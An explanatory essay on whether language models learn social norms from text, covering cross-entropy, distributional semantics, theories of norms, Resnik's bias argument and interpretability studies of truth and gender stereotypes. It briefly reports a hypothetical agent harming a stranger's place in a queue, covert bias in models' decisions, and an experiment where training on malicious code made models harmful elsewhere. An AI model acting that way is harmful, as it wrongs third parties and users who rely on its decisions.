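# Learning social norms from text: what statistical models capture and where they fall short

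## What language models learn from text, and what a social norm is

A language model is a computer system that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learn mostly by predicting enormous amounts of human-written text. That text is full of social norms, the mostly informal rules about how people should behave towards one another. Advice columns state these rules, and many novels have plots about someone breaking one. A model trained on this text learns a lot about social norms. Researchers disagree about how much it can learn this way, especially when a norm carries a judgement of right and wrong or depends on who holds power and who is vulnerable. The answer depends partly on what training on text rewards and partly on what kind of thing a norm is.

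### Predicting text

The computational linguist Philip Resnik sets out the standard definition of a language model in a position paper, *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024). Treat a language as a probability distribution over strings of words: "please pass the salt" has some chance of turning up, "salt the pass please" a far smaller one. A language model is a second distribution, which its developers build to approximate the first. Today's models work out the probability of a string one word at a time (strictly, one word or word fragment at a time), multiplying together the probability of each word given the words before it:

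p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Nobody knows the true probabilities of English, so developers score a model against a very large sample of real text. To compute this score, called the cross-entropy, they take the probability the model gave each word before seeing it, take minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability, and average the results. The score is higher, and therefore worse, when the model gave low probabilities to the words that came next. A word given a probability of one half scores 1 bit, a word given one eighth scores 3 bits, and a word given zero scores infinitely many. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the average.

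Suppose that in some body of text the words "on the escalator, stand on the" continue with "right" 70 times in 100 and with "left" the other 30. A model that gives each word a probability of 50 per cent has an average loss of 1 bit. A model that gives "right" 90 per cent does worse, at about 1.10 bits, because its loss is large each time the next word is "left". The lowest possible average is about 0.88 bits, which is the uncertainty in the text itself. A model reaches it only by giving "right" exactly 70 per cent and "left" 30 per cent. Any loss above that minimum is the model's relative entropy, which Resnik gives as the formal measure of a model's quality.

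Minimising cross-entropy therefore means matching the frequencies in the text. The calculation does not separately represent why writers favoured the right, or whether anyone minds people standing on the left. If some writers complain about people who stand on the left, those complaints are also text to predict, so the model's evidence of disapproval takes the same form as all its other evidence.

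### The company that words keep

The idea that word patterns carry meaning is much older than language models. Linguists call it the distributional hypothesis. Lenci (2008), in *Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research*, states that how similar two expressions are in meaning depends on how similar the linguistic contexts they can appear in are. Distributional modelling is the general term for learning about words, and about the world, from how often words occur and which other words they occur with.

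This approach is usually traced to two linguists of the 1950s. One of them, the American Zellig Harris, defined the distribution of a word in *Distributional Structure* (1954) as the sum of all its environments, meaning the other words that occur around it and their positions. He compared "oculist", "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". The first two fit into almost all the same sentences, apart from a few that contain both, such as one explaining that an oculist is just an eye-doctor with a fancier name. "Lawyer" shares some of these environments but not others, such as sentences about having one's eyes examined. Harris concluded that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution", but he denied in the same paper that the structure of a language matches any independently discoverable structure of meaning one to one.

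The British linguist J. R. Firth wrote the line that textbooks quote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". It appears in *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory* (1957), in a passage about the word "ass", which occurs in English phrases such as "you silly ass" and "don't be such an ass". Firth thought that neighbouring words gave part of a word's meaning and that another part came from what he called the context of situation: the participants, what they say and do, the objects around them, and the effect of the words. He wanted linguists to study how speech marks social hierarchy, inferiority and superiority, class and race. *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) argues that computer scientists cite Firth and Harris for a single theory, when Harris's theory covered only relations within language and Firth's also covered how words relate to people and things. The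 difference matters for norms because whether "you silly ass" is affectionate or contemptuous depends on who says it to whom, and a count of neighbouring words may not include that.

The distributional hypothesis has a strong form, which holds that meaning is distribution, and a weak form, which holds that distribution is only part of meaning. Resnik makes this distinction, finds the weak form in Harris, and argues that today's language models embody the strong form, so they cannot tell a fact from a prejudice. Lenci uses the same labels for a slightly different contrast, about minds. In his weak version, word patterns merely reflect meanings that come from elsewhere, while in his strong version, meeting words in context helps to form the meanings in people's minds. A person can accept Lenci's strong version and still reject the strong form in Resnik's sense, since experience of text may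 shape a concept without accounting for all of it.

### How two words become related without meeting

Distributional methods are useful largely because they can connect words that do not occur side by side. Suppose someone has counted how often three activities appear with certain other words in a small collection of sentences. The numbers are invented.

| | "rude" | "apologised" | "soil" | "weekend" | either of the other two activities |
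|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eavesdropping | 8 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| queue-jumping | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| gardening | 0 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

No sentence mentions both eavesdropping and queue-jumping, as the last column shows. But we can still compare the two activities by treating each row as the coordinates of a point in space and comparing the directions in which the points lie. The common measure is the cosine, which is the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the product of the two rows' lengths. Each row here has length 9 (the square root of 81). The cosine for eavesdropping and queue-jumping is (48 + 24 + 0 + 3) / 81 = 0.93, close to the maximum of 1. For eavesdropping and gardening, it is 8 / 81 = 0.10.

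The link runs through other words that occur near both, here mainly "rude" and "apologised". In a real-life example from Resnik, *Les Misérables* and Thermopylae seldom occur together, but "outnumbered" turns up near both. Longer chains work too, and a large model uses huge numbers of them without a table. Training the model to predict words adjusts the lists of numbers that represent them, until words that occur in similar contexts have similar lists. *Distributional Semantics*, an encyclopedia entry by Boleda (2026), describes language models as a generalisation of the older methods, with such lists at the bottom layer and grammatical and reasoning abilities above. These indirect links allow a model to produce a sensible answer about a breach of manners that its training text hardly mentions.

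A score of 0.93 doesn't show what the two activities have in common. They might be close because people disapprove of both, or because both happen in public places among strangers. A model that reads whole sentences has far more evidence than one number, but that evidence can still fit more than one explanation.

### Pretraining and post-training

Developers build a modern language model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given and has no particular tendency to be helpful or polite. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, using example conversations, human ratings or written principles. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces several answers, people rate or rank them, and developers use the ratings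 to train a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. They then adjust the original model towards answers that the second model scores highly, usually with a penalty for changing it too much. A chatbot's manners therefore come from at least two sources: the pretraining text, written by a very large number of people, and the judgments of a much smaller group whom a company chose and instructed.

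### What people do and what they demand

"Norm" is a slippery word. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Rules We Live By* (2006), asks readers to picture a society whose laws forbid bribing officials and where many people personally condemn the practice, yet where bribes are common and nobody makes much fuss. A descriptive norm is what people commonly do in a situation, and in this society they pay. An injunctive norm is what people approve or disapprove of, and many of them disapprove of paying. (Bicchieri herself uses "descriptive norm" more narrowly, for patterns such as fashions, which people follow because they want to do as others do.)

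Watching behaviour is a poor way to find out which norms are in force. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but this is not a social norm, because they would do so whatever their neighbours did. Prohibitions are even harder to detect, since the main evidence of a rule against staring at passers-by is the absence of staring. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who reported that the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers, mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and put them in debt. They hunted alone to avoid meeting anyone with a claim to a share. The norm of returning favours explained much of what they did, although an observer might never have seen anyone return a favour.

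On Bicchieri's account, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it exists and applies to a certain kind of situation, and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation), and that enough others expect them to follow it and are perhaps ready to punish them if they do not (a normative expectation). A norm can therefore exist even when hardly anyone follows it, because people who would follow it if they had these expectations may not have them. Bicchieri presents this as a reconstruction and does not suppose that people consciously reason this way, since most norm-following is automatic.

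The prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, shows how the expectations affect behavior. Two people each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each. If both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. A player who cares only about the money defects whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation instead ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, cheating a cooperator third and being cheated last. Two such players each do best by matching the other's choice, so what each one does depends on what they expect the other to do.

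The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) presents an alternative to Bicchieri's analysis from Geoffrey Brennan and colleagues, who hold that a norm exists in a group when a significant share of members personally support a principle and a significant share know that others do. The two accounts differ on norms that people dislike. Bicchieri describes a community where most women would rather not wear a veil, but each assumes the others comply out of conviction and feels bound to conform. Her account counts this as a social norm, while Brennan's does so only if the group has enough sincere supporters. Under either theory, the case is difficult for anyone learning norms from text, because people's private opinions can differ from what they publicly endorse, and they write down much more of what they publicly endorse.

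### When a norm contains a judgement

Some rules can be followed without judging whether they are good or fair. For example, a visitor can learn "drive on the right" and apply it to any new road. A value-laden norm is one that nobody can state in full without judging what is good, bad, fair or harmful.

Many social norms concern small, everyday matters. For *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), paid crowd workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about everyday life, with a focus on English-speaking North America. One rule is that it is rude to run a blender at 5am. But a blender in an empty house bothers nobody, a leaf blower at the same hour is worse, and a parent preparing food for a sick child might expect some forgiveness. No list of machines and hours can replace the judgement that connects these cases, which is that it is inconsiderate to ruin other people's sleep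 for one's own convenience.

Relations between unequal parties add a further difficulty. The leading example in *Social Chemistry 101* is a person who wants to call the police on the neighbours. People expect one another to report crimes, but they also expect neighbours to stay on good terms. In a footnote, Forbes and colleagues add that the call might be worse if the neighbours are African American, because of racial profiling. The act and the words for it are the same, but the neighbours risk more harm when officers arrive, while the caller risks little. A full statement of the norm has to include that difference as a reason. A model that has only the sentence "I called the police on my neighbours" lacks a fact that the judgement depends on.

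A value-laden norm is not necessarily a good one. Societies have long upheld norms that discriminate against women and minorities, and such norms can meet all of Bicchieri's conditions. Knowing what a community demands is therefore not enough to know whether the demand is just.

### Predicting, representing and acting on a norm

A claim that a language model "has learned" a norm may mean any of three things. Take the norm against jumping a queue.

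A model predicts a norm when its output matches what people in some group would say. For example, it completes "jumping the queue is" with "rude", or gives the act about the same rating as most survey respondents would.

A language model represents a norm as a norm when something inside it separates what people demand of one another from what they usually do, so that its answers change in the right way when the facts change. If told that everybody pushes in at a certain bus stop, such a model would change its prediction of what the next passenger will do, but it would not infer that the people waiting there approve. If told that a queue had let a man with a bleeding hand go to the front, it would not treat his going first as a violation.

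Acting on the norm means following it during a task where nobody has raised the subject. For example, an AI agent asked to get its user an early appointment might find that it can do so by bumping a stranger down the list. An agent that acts on the norm would leave the stranger's place unchanged.

The abilities to predict, represent and act on norms can occur separately in people, so there is little reason to assume that they occur together in machines. Someone who condemns bribery but pays a bribe represents a norm without acting on it, while a child who says "sorry" on cue may act on a norm without much grasp of it. Each ability also requires different evidence. Agreement with survey answers is evidence about prediction. To test representation, an experimenter has to change who is involved, or what people commonly do, and see whether the model's verdict changes as it should, or else examine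 the model's internal workings. Only behaviour in tasks shows whether a model acts on a norm, and its answer to a direct question about queues is weak evidence of this.

The size of the gap between predicting a norm and representing it is disputed, and underlying this is an old philosophical disagreement about whether any record of behaviour can settle what a rule requires. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) write that any socially adept actor must "ascertain and represent what is appropriate" and then act accordingly. Yet they also model human decisions, including decisions to follow norms, as pattern completion, much like a language model's prediction of the next word. If they are right about people, a good enough predictor may already have most of what it takes to represent a norm, though it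 could still fail to act on that norm. Leibo and colleagues expect systems built on language models to fail in ways that resemble a stage actor forgetting which part to play, and a system that can continue a story about an honest clerk can also continue one about a corrupt clerk.

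## Whether word statistics can separate meaning, fact and prejudice

People who follow a norm against stereotyping avoid using some patterns, even statistically real ones, which makes the norm hard for a system that learns by matching patterns. Resnik argues that large language models, as currently designed, cannot avoid harmful bias. His paper appeared as a preprint in June 2024 and in *Computational Linguistics* in September 2025.

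### Resnik's argument

Resnik's argument starts from the training goal, which is to match the probabilities of human text. That text depends on things nobody can observe directly, such as grammar, a rough grasp of physics, and beliefs about other people. A model could in theory match the text without reproducing any of these, but Resnik thinks it "would be shocking" if models as good as today's had not picked up important parts of them. Anyone who thinks that models learn to understand language from text alone already assumes something similar. But people's heads also contain racial and gender stereotypes, extreme nationalism and misinformation that they take for fact, and a model that recovers what lies behind the text will recover those too.

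The argument depends on the claim that a model cannot tell the good material from the bad. Resnik gives the example that nurses are healthcare workers, are likely to wear blue at work, and are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. All three statements are statistically true in the United States today.

Working in healthcare is part of what "nurse" means, so it is a contradiction to call someone a nurse and deny that they work in healthcare. (Resnik sets aside exceptions such as a nurse on medical leave.) The association between nurses and blue clothing is only statistical. Nurses would still be nurses if their hospital switched to green, and guessing that someone in blue scrubs is a nurse wrongs nobody. The association with dresses is also statistical, since most nurses are women. But if a party guest met a man in a suit and a woman in a dress and assumed that the woman was more likely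 to be a nurse, many people would object, even if the odds support the guess.

According to Resnik, pretraining gives a model no basis for separating meaning, fact and prejudice. "Nurse" appears far more often near "hospital" than near "theater" because of what the word means. It appears far more often with "she" and "her" because of who does which jobs, and at what pay. Both patterns reach the model as word frequencies, and training rewards it for matching both. Resnik concludes that later corrections, including human feedback, come too late because they adjust a model in which all these associations are already mixed.

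### How the associations run together

The indirect links that make distributional methods useful also spread prejudice. In an invented collection of text, "nurse" occurs 6 times near "patients", 3 near "scrubs" and 6 near "she". "Paramedic" occurs 8 times near "patients", once near "scrubs" and 4 times near "she". "Secretary" occurs 7 times near "she", 4 near "typing" and 4 near "invoices". Each word's vector of counts has length 9, so the cosine for "nurse" and "paramedic" is (48 + 3 + 24) / 81 = 0.93. For "nurse" and "secretary", which share only "she", it is 42 / 81 = 0.52.

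The word "she" accounts for all of the similarity between nurses and secretaries, and for about a third of the similarity between nurses and paramedics. But each cosine is a single number that doesn't separate the contributions of meaning, clothing and gender.

In a table this small, the bias could easily be removed by deleting the column for "she". A language model has no such table, and there may be no single number in it that represents "she". Deleting the word would not be enough, since "her", "Mrs" and "midwife" carry much of the same information, and the words that occur near them carry some of it too. Resnik describes models as built from relationships among relationships. He therefore expects a bias that developers suppress in one place to reappear elsewhere, and he cites an experiment in which training models to write malicious code also made their answers on unrelated subjects harmful.

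### Two formulas for bias

Resnik offers two formulas for bias. He does not regard them as definitive, and his argument does not depend on them. Both use relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities P lies from another set Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(o) × log₂ [P(o) / Q(o)]

The sum runs over the possible outputs o. The result is zero when P and Q agree and grows as they move apart.

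The formula for bias in general compares a system's output for a particular input, a, with its output before it has seen any input. Leaving out the symbol for the system's internal parameters, it is:

B = 1 / D(P(o | a) ‖ P(o))

Suppose a bank's system approves half of all loan applications. If it gives an applicant with an excellent file a 90 per cent chance of approval, the divergence is 0.53 bits and the bias is 1.9. If it gives the same applicant 60 per cent, the divergence is 0.029 bits and the bias is about 34. If it gives 50 per cent whatever the file contains, the divergence is zero and the bias is infinite. This fits Resnik's idea that a biased system follows its prior leanings and disregards the evidence. However, a careful system will also give 50 per cent to an applicant who really is average, and will then count as infinitely biased. Averaging the divergence over many applicants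 before taking the inverse would solve this.

The formula for harmful bias compares the output in two conditions. In one, the system uses its full representation of the input, r_f(a). In the other, it uses the same representation without any information that it would be wrong to use, r_n(a). Resnik prints it as:

B_h = 1 / D(P(o | r_f(a)) ‖ P(o | r_n(a)))

Suppose three systems screen a woman's application for a job as a surgeon, and it would be wrong to take her sex into account.

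| System | Chance of interview, sex included | Chance of interview, sex removed | Divergence in bits | Harmful bias as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies heavily on sex | 20% | 50% | 0.278 | 3.6 |
| Relies slightly on sex | 49% | 50% | 0.0003 | about 3,500 |
| Ignores sex | 50% | 50% | 0 | infinite |

The printed formula ranks the systems backwards, and the fairest one gets an infinite score. The preprint and the published version both contain this error. The inverse belongs in the general formula, where a small divergence means that a system is ignoring evidence it should use. In the formula for harmful bias, a small divergence means that the system is ignoring information it should not use, which is what a fair system does. Resnik's own description in words is the extent to which the output arises from improper uses of information, and this calls for the divergence itself:

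B_h = D(P(o | r_f(a)) ‖ P(o | r_n(a)))

With this correction, the three systems score 0.278, 0.0003 and 0. Anyone using the corrected formula to measure harmful bias must decide which information is improper for the purpose, a decision no calculation makes for them, and there must be a way to remove that information. If gender is as thoroughly mixed into a model as Resnik thinks, removing it will either leave traces or also remove legitimate knowledge.

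### Whether good odds excuse the assumption

Within days of the preprint, readers were disputing the party example in the comments on *Stochastic parrots extended*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. Philip Taylor imagined a party attended only by surgeons and nurses. He cited British figures that 91 per cent of nurses and midwives are women and that male consultant surgeons outnumber female ones by about eight to one. A woman at that party is probably a nurse, and Taylor saw nothing wrong with thinking so. He reasoned the same way about police who more often stop drivers from a group with a higher rate of carrying drugs or weapons. Gregory Kusnick replied that a guest who approaches every woman there as a probable nurse will sooner or later get into trouble, and would do better to ask.

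Resnik granted that a claim about what is likely is subtler than a claim about what is true of an individual. He gave the example of a bank that refuses a loan only because the applicant belongs to a group with a higher default rate. He argued that the bank goes wrong by treating group membership as the only thing that matters. Suppose that 10 per cent of borrowers in the group default, but only 2 per cent of borrowers with steady jobs and savings do, whatever their group. A bank that looks only at the group will estimate a 10 per cent risk for a member with a steady job and savings, five times the actual risk.

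This explains part of what is wrong with the bank's decision, but not why blue clothing is different. Someone who guesses a person's job from their blue scrubs also relies on a single property, and Resnik finds that acceptable. Another reader, Jarek Weckwerth, asked why this is all right for some groups and not others. The diagnosis also fails if group membership still predicts default after the bank has considered everything else, since many people would still object to using it.

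A reader called Anubis Bard gave a better explanation, writing that the assumption about women helps to perpetuate a sexist past. Blue scrubs have no comparable history. Counting how often nurses wear scrubs or dresses will not reveal that reason, so the objections do not refute Resnik's argument on this point.

### What the rest of the text adds

However, language models learn from far more than the words that occur near "nurse". Their training text includes complaints from female surgeons whose patients take them for nurses, workplace guidance on stereotyping, and arguments like the one on Language Log. Predicting such text well requires some grasp of which assumptions people resent. Suppose a guest in a story asks a woman in a dress which ward she nurses on, and she coldly corrects the guest. A model that gives a high probability to "a surgeon" as her actual job will have a lower loss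 than one that has learned only that women in hospitals tend to be nurses.

Text also shows how widely a generalisation holds. In *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024) collected 2,873 sentences in which people generalise, such as "Yellow potatoes have white flowers". They tested which option, "all", "most", "some" or no such word, made the rest of each sentence easiest for Mistral models to predict. Most often it was the option the writer had used. This suggests that a model can learn how common something is, as well as which words go together. Knowing how common something is does not help with the nurse example, though, because "most" may suit both the blue clothing and the dress.

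Resnik's claim that models have "no basis" for telling the statements apart combines two claims. The first, that the training objective does not mark the difference, is correct, since cross-entropy treats a stereotype and a complaint about the stereotype alike, as words to predict. The second, that the trained model does not represent the difference, does not follow from the first, because a model may learn to represent a distinction that nobody labelled if doing so improves its predictions. The Canadian writer Stephen Downes raised this doubt in a short comment on the preprint, writing that the inability Resnik alleges was "not so clear" to him.

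One experiment shows how a language model can learn to distinguish true claims from false ones without labels. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained very small models on sequences of two claims, each pairing a subject with an attribute (for example, the capital of France with Paris). Either both claims were correct or both had random attributes, and the sequences were not labelled as true or false. A model that detects a false first claim can predict the second better, because the second attribute will also be random. The models memorised the correct pairs within about 1,000 batches of training data. After around 7,500 batches, they developed an internal signal that separated true sequences from false ones.

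Ravfogel and colleagues found signs of the same thing in ordinary text and in a larger model. In a collection of news articles, false statements appeared together about twice as often as expected by chance. They also tested Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. After reading two false sentences, it assigned the correct answer to the next question less than a quarter of the probability it assigned after true sentences.

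A model might similarly learn that some assumptions are unfair, since a writer who objects to one stereotype probably objects to others. But in these small experiments, the "true" attribute was the most frequent one for its subject. A model that identified truth only by frequency would classify a prejudice as true if most writers shared it.

### Evidence about meaning and fact

Resnik acknowledges that he has not proved that models lack the distinctions between meaning, fact and prejudice. He asks critics for a convincing counter-argument or valid evidence. He considers a model's answers to direct questions insufficient because of covert bias, where a model can describe a group favorably when asked but still produce decisions that disadvantage its members.

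One of the closest tests of the difference between the healthcare statement and the blue-clothing statement does not meet this demand. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, compared properties that things have because of what they are with properties they merely tend to have. On a scale from −3 (completely false) to 3 (completely true), people rated "airplanes have wings" at 2.9 and "airplanes have passengers" at 1.8. Adding "because they are airplanes" lowered the rating for wings only to 2.6, but lowered the rating for passengers to 0.6. Hu and colleagues collected such ratings for 208 statements and tested whether language models made the same distinction.

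In six older models, including BERT and GPT-2, airplanes were closer to wings than to passengers. But the difference largely disappeared once Hu and colleagues controlled for how common each property is, so it mostly reflected frequency. GPT-3.5 barely separated the two kinds of property after the same adjustment, but GPT-4 separated them clearly. GPT-4's average ratings of statements correlated with people's ratings at 0.61, compared with 0.21 to 0.28 for the older models.

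However, Hu and colleagues measured the older models from their internal numbers and tested the GPT models by asking them questions, so the difference in results could come from the models, the method or both. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been through post-training, so text prediction alone may not explain their success. The paper was posted in July 2026, when all the models it tested were already several years old.

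Studies of models' internal states come closer to what Resnik wants. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every word. Researchers can treat each list as a point in space. If some direction in that space separates two kinds of sentence, the model's internal state contains information that distinguishes them. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for such directions using sentences about events that were probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) or inconceivable (with yesterday). In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions sorted new pairs of sentences as well as the model's own probabilities did, and sometimes much better.

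The evidence from probabilities is more mixed. *Shades of Zero* (2025) found that, on average, models rank the four kinds of event in the expected order. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025), which tested 35 base models, found that their predictions do not reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones. A model can evidently represent a distinction internally that its word predictions do not clearly reflect. This is evidence against a blanket claim that training on text erases the difference between nonsense and rarity. It bears only indirectly on the nurse example, because calling someone who does not work in healthcare a nurse is a subtler error than chilling a drink with yesterday.

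A model's internal states are also a limited guide to whether a statement is true. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, re-examined earlier findings that models encode truth internally. The findings held only partly in two open models and carried over poorly to text the models had written themselves. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes related work from 2025, in which classifiers that detected truth from a model's internal state worked on similar tasks but failed on different ones. Models may encode several narrow signals of truth rather than a general one.

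*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) agrees with Resnik that training text does not distinguish truths of meaning ("all bachelors are unmarried") from truths of fact ("brown cows are dangerous"). It adds that this division may not be clean even in principle, which would weaken any criticism that relies on it. The nurse example needs only a rough division. A more serious problem is that the division does not isolate prejudice, since the blue clothing and the dress are both matters of fact.

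### Evidence about gender and stereotype

Gender provides a more direct test, because some words have a gender by definition ("queen") and others only by association ("nurse"). Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues addressed this problem in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), when systems still gave each word a single fixed list of numbers. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) describes their method, which takes pairs such as "she" and "he", finds the difference within each pair, and uses the main direction the differences share as a gender direction. An algorithm can then reduce bias by changing where a word lies along that direction.

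The method does not show which words ought to have a gender, so people had to decide. The Bolukbasi dataset scores each profession twice on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male), once for the gender in the word's definition and once for stereotype.

An and colleagues built a gender direction in four open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They used only words like "she" and "he", but the direction also responded to stereotypes. The same first name scored as more feminine in a sentence about a nurse and tended to score as more masculine in one about a comedian. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) reports that when BERT, an older type of model, processes Dutch, a single gender direction similarly combines feminine word endings with stereotypes about who does which job.

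In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) tried to separate gender stereotypes from factual gender in Llama 2 and Llama 3. They wanted "he" and "she" to be equally likely after "The salesperson laughed because", but "he" to remain more likely after "The king laughed because". They used 219 professions from the Bolukbasi dataset to find the stereotype inside the models, and 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen" to find factual gender. They then edited the models to remove the stereotype and protect the factual gender.

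The edit only partly separated stereotype from factual gender. Factual gender was concentrated in a few dimensions of the models' internal states, while stereotype was spread over many. Across three models, the edit reduced the effect of stereotype on the choice of pronoun by 45 to 51 per cent, but it also reduced the effect of factual gender, which it was designed to protect, by 36 to 40 per cent. The edit also lowered Llama 3 8B's scores on two sets of school science questions, from 67.1 to 63.5 per cent and from 39.9 to 37.9 per cent.

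These results count against the strictest reading of Resnik, in which a model's representation makes no distinction at all. If definition and stereotype were identical inside the models, no edit could have affected one more than the other. But the two overlap heavily, and Limisiewicz and colleagues needed human labels to find the difference. Their experiment also leaves open whether the models use the difference when nobody edits them.

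In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) studied how stereotypes affect the output of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. One test item describes a grandson and grandfather booking a cab by phone, states that the grandson was struggling with the app, and asks who was uncomfortable with the phone. A simple classifier was best at telling stereotyped answers from factual ones in the middle layers, but the internal differences influenced the output most in the final layer, 36 to 53 per cent of the model's depth later.

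The classifier may have detected a contradiction rather than the stereotype, because answering "the grandfather" also contradicts the story. Tumurchuluun and colleagues also disabled individual internal features to see how the output changed. None of the features they tested had the same effect across all the social categories, such as age, disability and sexual orientation. This doesn't support the idea that these models have a single general signal for prejudice.

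The models in these studies of gender and stereotype are much smaller than the leading systems of late 2026, which may separate definition from stereotype better. Favourable test results alone would not convince Resnik, who says that confidence in most technologies rests partly on understanding how they work. Doctors who introduce a cancer treatment that uses the immune system know to watch for autoimmune problems because they understand the mechanism. Without comparable knowledge of language models, he expects developers to keep testing and patching endlessly as new problems appear. It is reasonable to require such knowledge before declaring a model safe, but less is enough to test his original claim. A single well-controlled study of a model's internals could show that the model represents a distinction, even if nobody could yet guarantee its behaviour.

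### Resnik's other replies

Some critics asked whether biased models harm anyone. Resnik looked for systematic studies of real-world harm and, to his surprise, had difficulty finding any. Most of the evidence came from laboratory tests and hypothetical decisions. He replied that regulators delay a drug that looks dangerous in the laboratory without waiting for it to injure people. That supports caution, but the size of the harm is still unknown.

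Others have pointed out that people are biased too. Resnik answers that societies have long experience of human bias and developed ways to deal with it. Many Black parents in the United States, for instance, prepare their children for encounters with the police. Users have little comparable experience with language models. He adds that developers can redesign a model in a way that nobody can redesign a society.

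He also accepts that his conclusion depends on the assumption that developers build one general-purpose model for all users and train it on a huge, largely unselected body of human text, with no evidence from outside text. Developers already train some leading models on images as well, although photographs of hospitals would show the same imbalance between male and female nurses.

### Building the distinction into the model

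Resnik's paper is mainly about the problem, but it suggests a direction for solving it. A model could separate a word's standing meaning, which stays stable over long periods, from what the word conveys in a particular context. The standing meaning of "nurse" would include healthcare and exclude gender. He points to a 2022 study by Dallas Card and colleagues that uses a similar contrast to measure the dehumanisation of immigrants. The standing meaning of "Mexican" involves being human and coming from a certain country, so contexts that associate Mexicans with vermin or disease stand out. In an interview for Maryland Today's *To Make Better AI, Stop Tackling Problems ‘Whack-a-Mole’-Style, UMD Researcher Says* (2025), he suggested giving meaning and factuality "a privileged status" in how models learn. He agrees that older AI systems that relied on hand-written definitions failed, and he does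 not want to return to them.

Standing meaning is stable, which might make it possible to find without labelling every word by hand. Limisiewicz and colleagues note that women made up over 70 per cent of doctors in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia in 2021, compared with 36 per cent in the United States. In text from all these countries, the link between doctors and patients should stay constant while the link between doctors and men varies. But some prejudices are centuries old and exist in many languages, so a stability test might misclassify them as meaning.

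Standing meaning would also solve only part of the problem. It separates the healthcare statement from the other two, but doesn't separate the blue clothing from the dress. Much of a language model's usefulness comes from passing facts, such as what nurses usually wear or what a flight usually costs, so developers could not discard everything outside standing meaning. Resnik therefore also suggests rules against using certain categories of information for certain inferences. For example, a model might have to ignore somebody's sex when guessing their job, but would have to use it when estimating their risk of ovarian cancer.

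Somebody would have to write such rules for many purposes and enforce them against indirect clues such as a name or a hobby. Resnik wants these rules to come from open and well-informed ethical reasoning rather than from small groups of technologists. He says his approach would "quite possibly" produce less useful models, at least for some time, but argues that putting usefulness and speed first is a choice. In the Maryland Today interview, he said fundamental changes were unlikely because so much money is tied up in the current approach.

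## Whether a pattern of behaviour can fix what ought to be done

Resnik thinks word statistics cannot settle which inferences a model should be allowed to draw, so he wants people to decide this by ethical reasoning. Philosophers have raised a broader doubt. Even a complete record of how people behave, including everything they say, might not show which rules they are following. If it did, it still might not show that the rules are good.

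### What Hume's gap forbids

The best-known argument about whether facts can justify a rule comes from David Hume's *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* (1740). Hume noticed that writers on morality begin with statements about what is the case, concerning God or human affairs, and then move without comment to statements about what ought to be the case. He argued that because "ought" expresses a new relation, these writers should explain why it follows from premises of a different kind.

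"Nearly everyone at this bus stop queues, so you ought to queue" is therefore not a valid argument. Adding "you ought to do what nearly everyone does" would make it valid, but that premise is a bad one and already contains an "ought". A better argument is that pushing in makes other people wait longer for no good reason, and that nobody ought to make people wait for no good reason. This argument still depends heavily on facts. Hume gave reason the role of supplying them, since people can use it to discover what exists and what their actions will cause.

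The many "oughts" in a language model's training text do not close the gap between what people do and what they ought to do. For a learner, a forum post that reads "you ought to queue" is only evidence that somebody wrote it. Inferring "pushing in is wrong" from "most writers condemn pushing in" requires a further premise, that most writers are right about such things. Developers assume this premise when they count a model's agreement with its text, or with a panel of raters, as moral success. The premise is reasonable for queueing but would have led to terrible conclusions about slavery in a society of slave-owners.

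Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" concerns what justifies a conclusion, and a learner can reach true conclusions in ways that do not justify them. Children pick up most of their early moral views from what adults say and how they react, which does not make those views false. So the gap does not show that a machine trained on text will get moral questions wrong.

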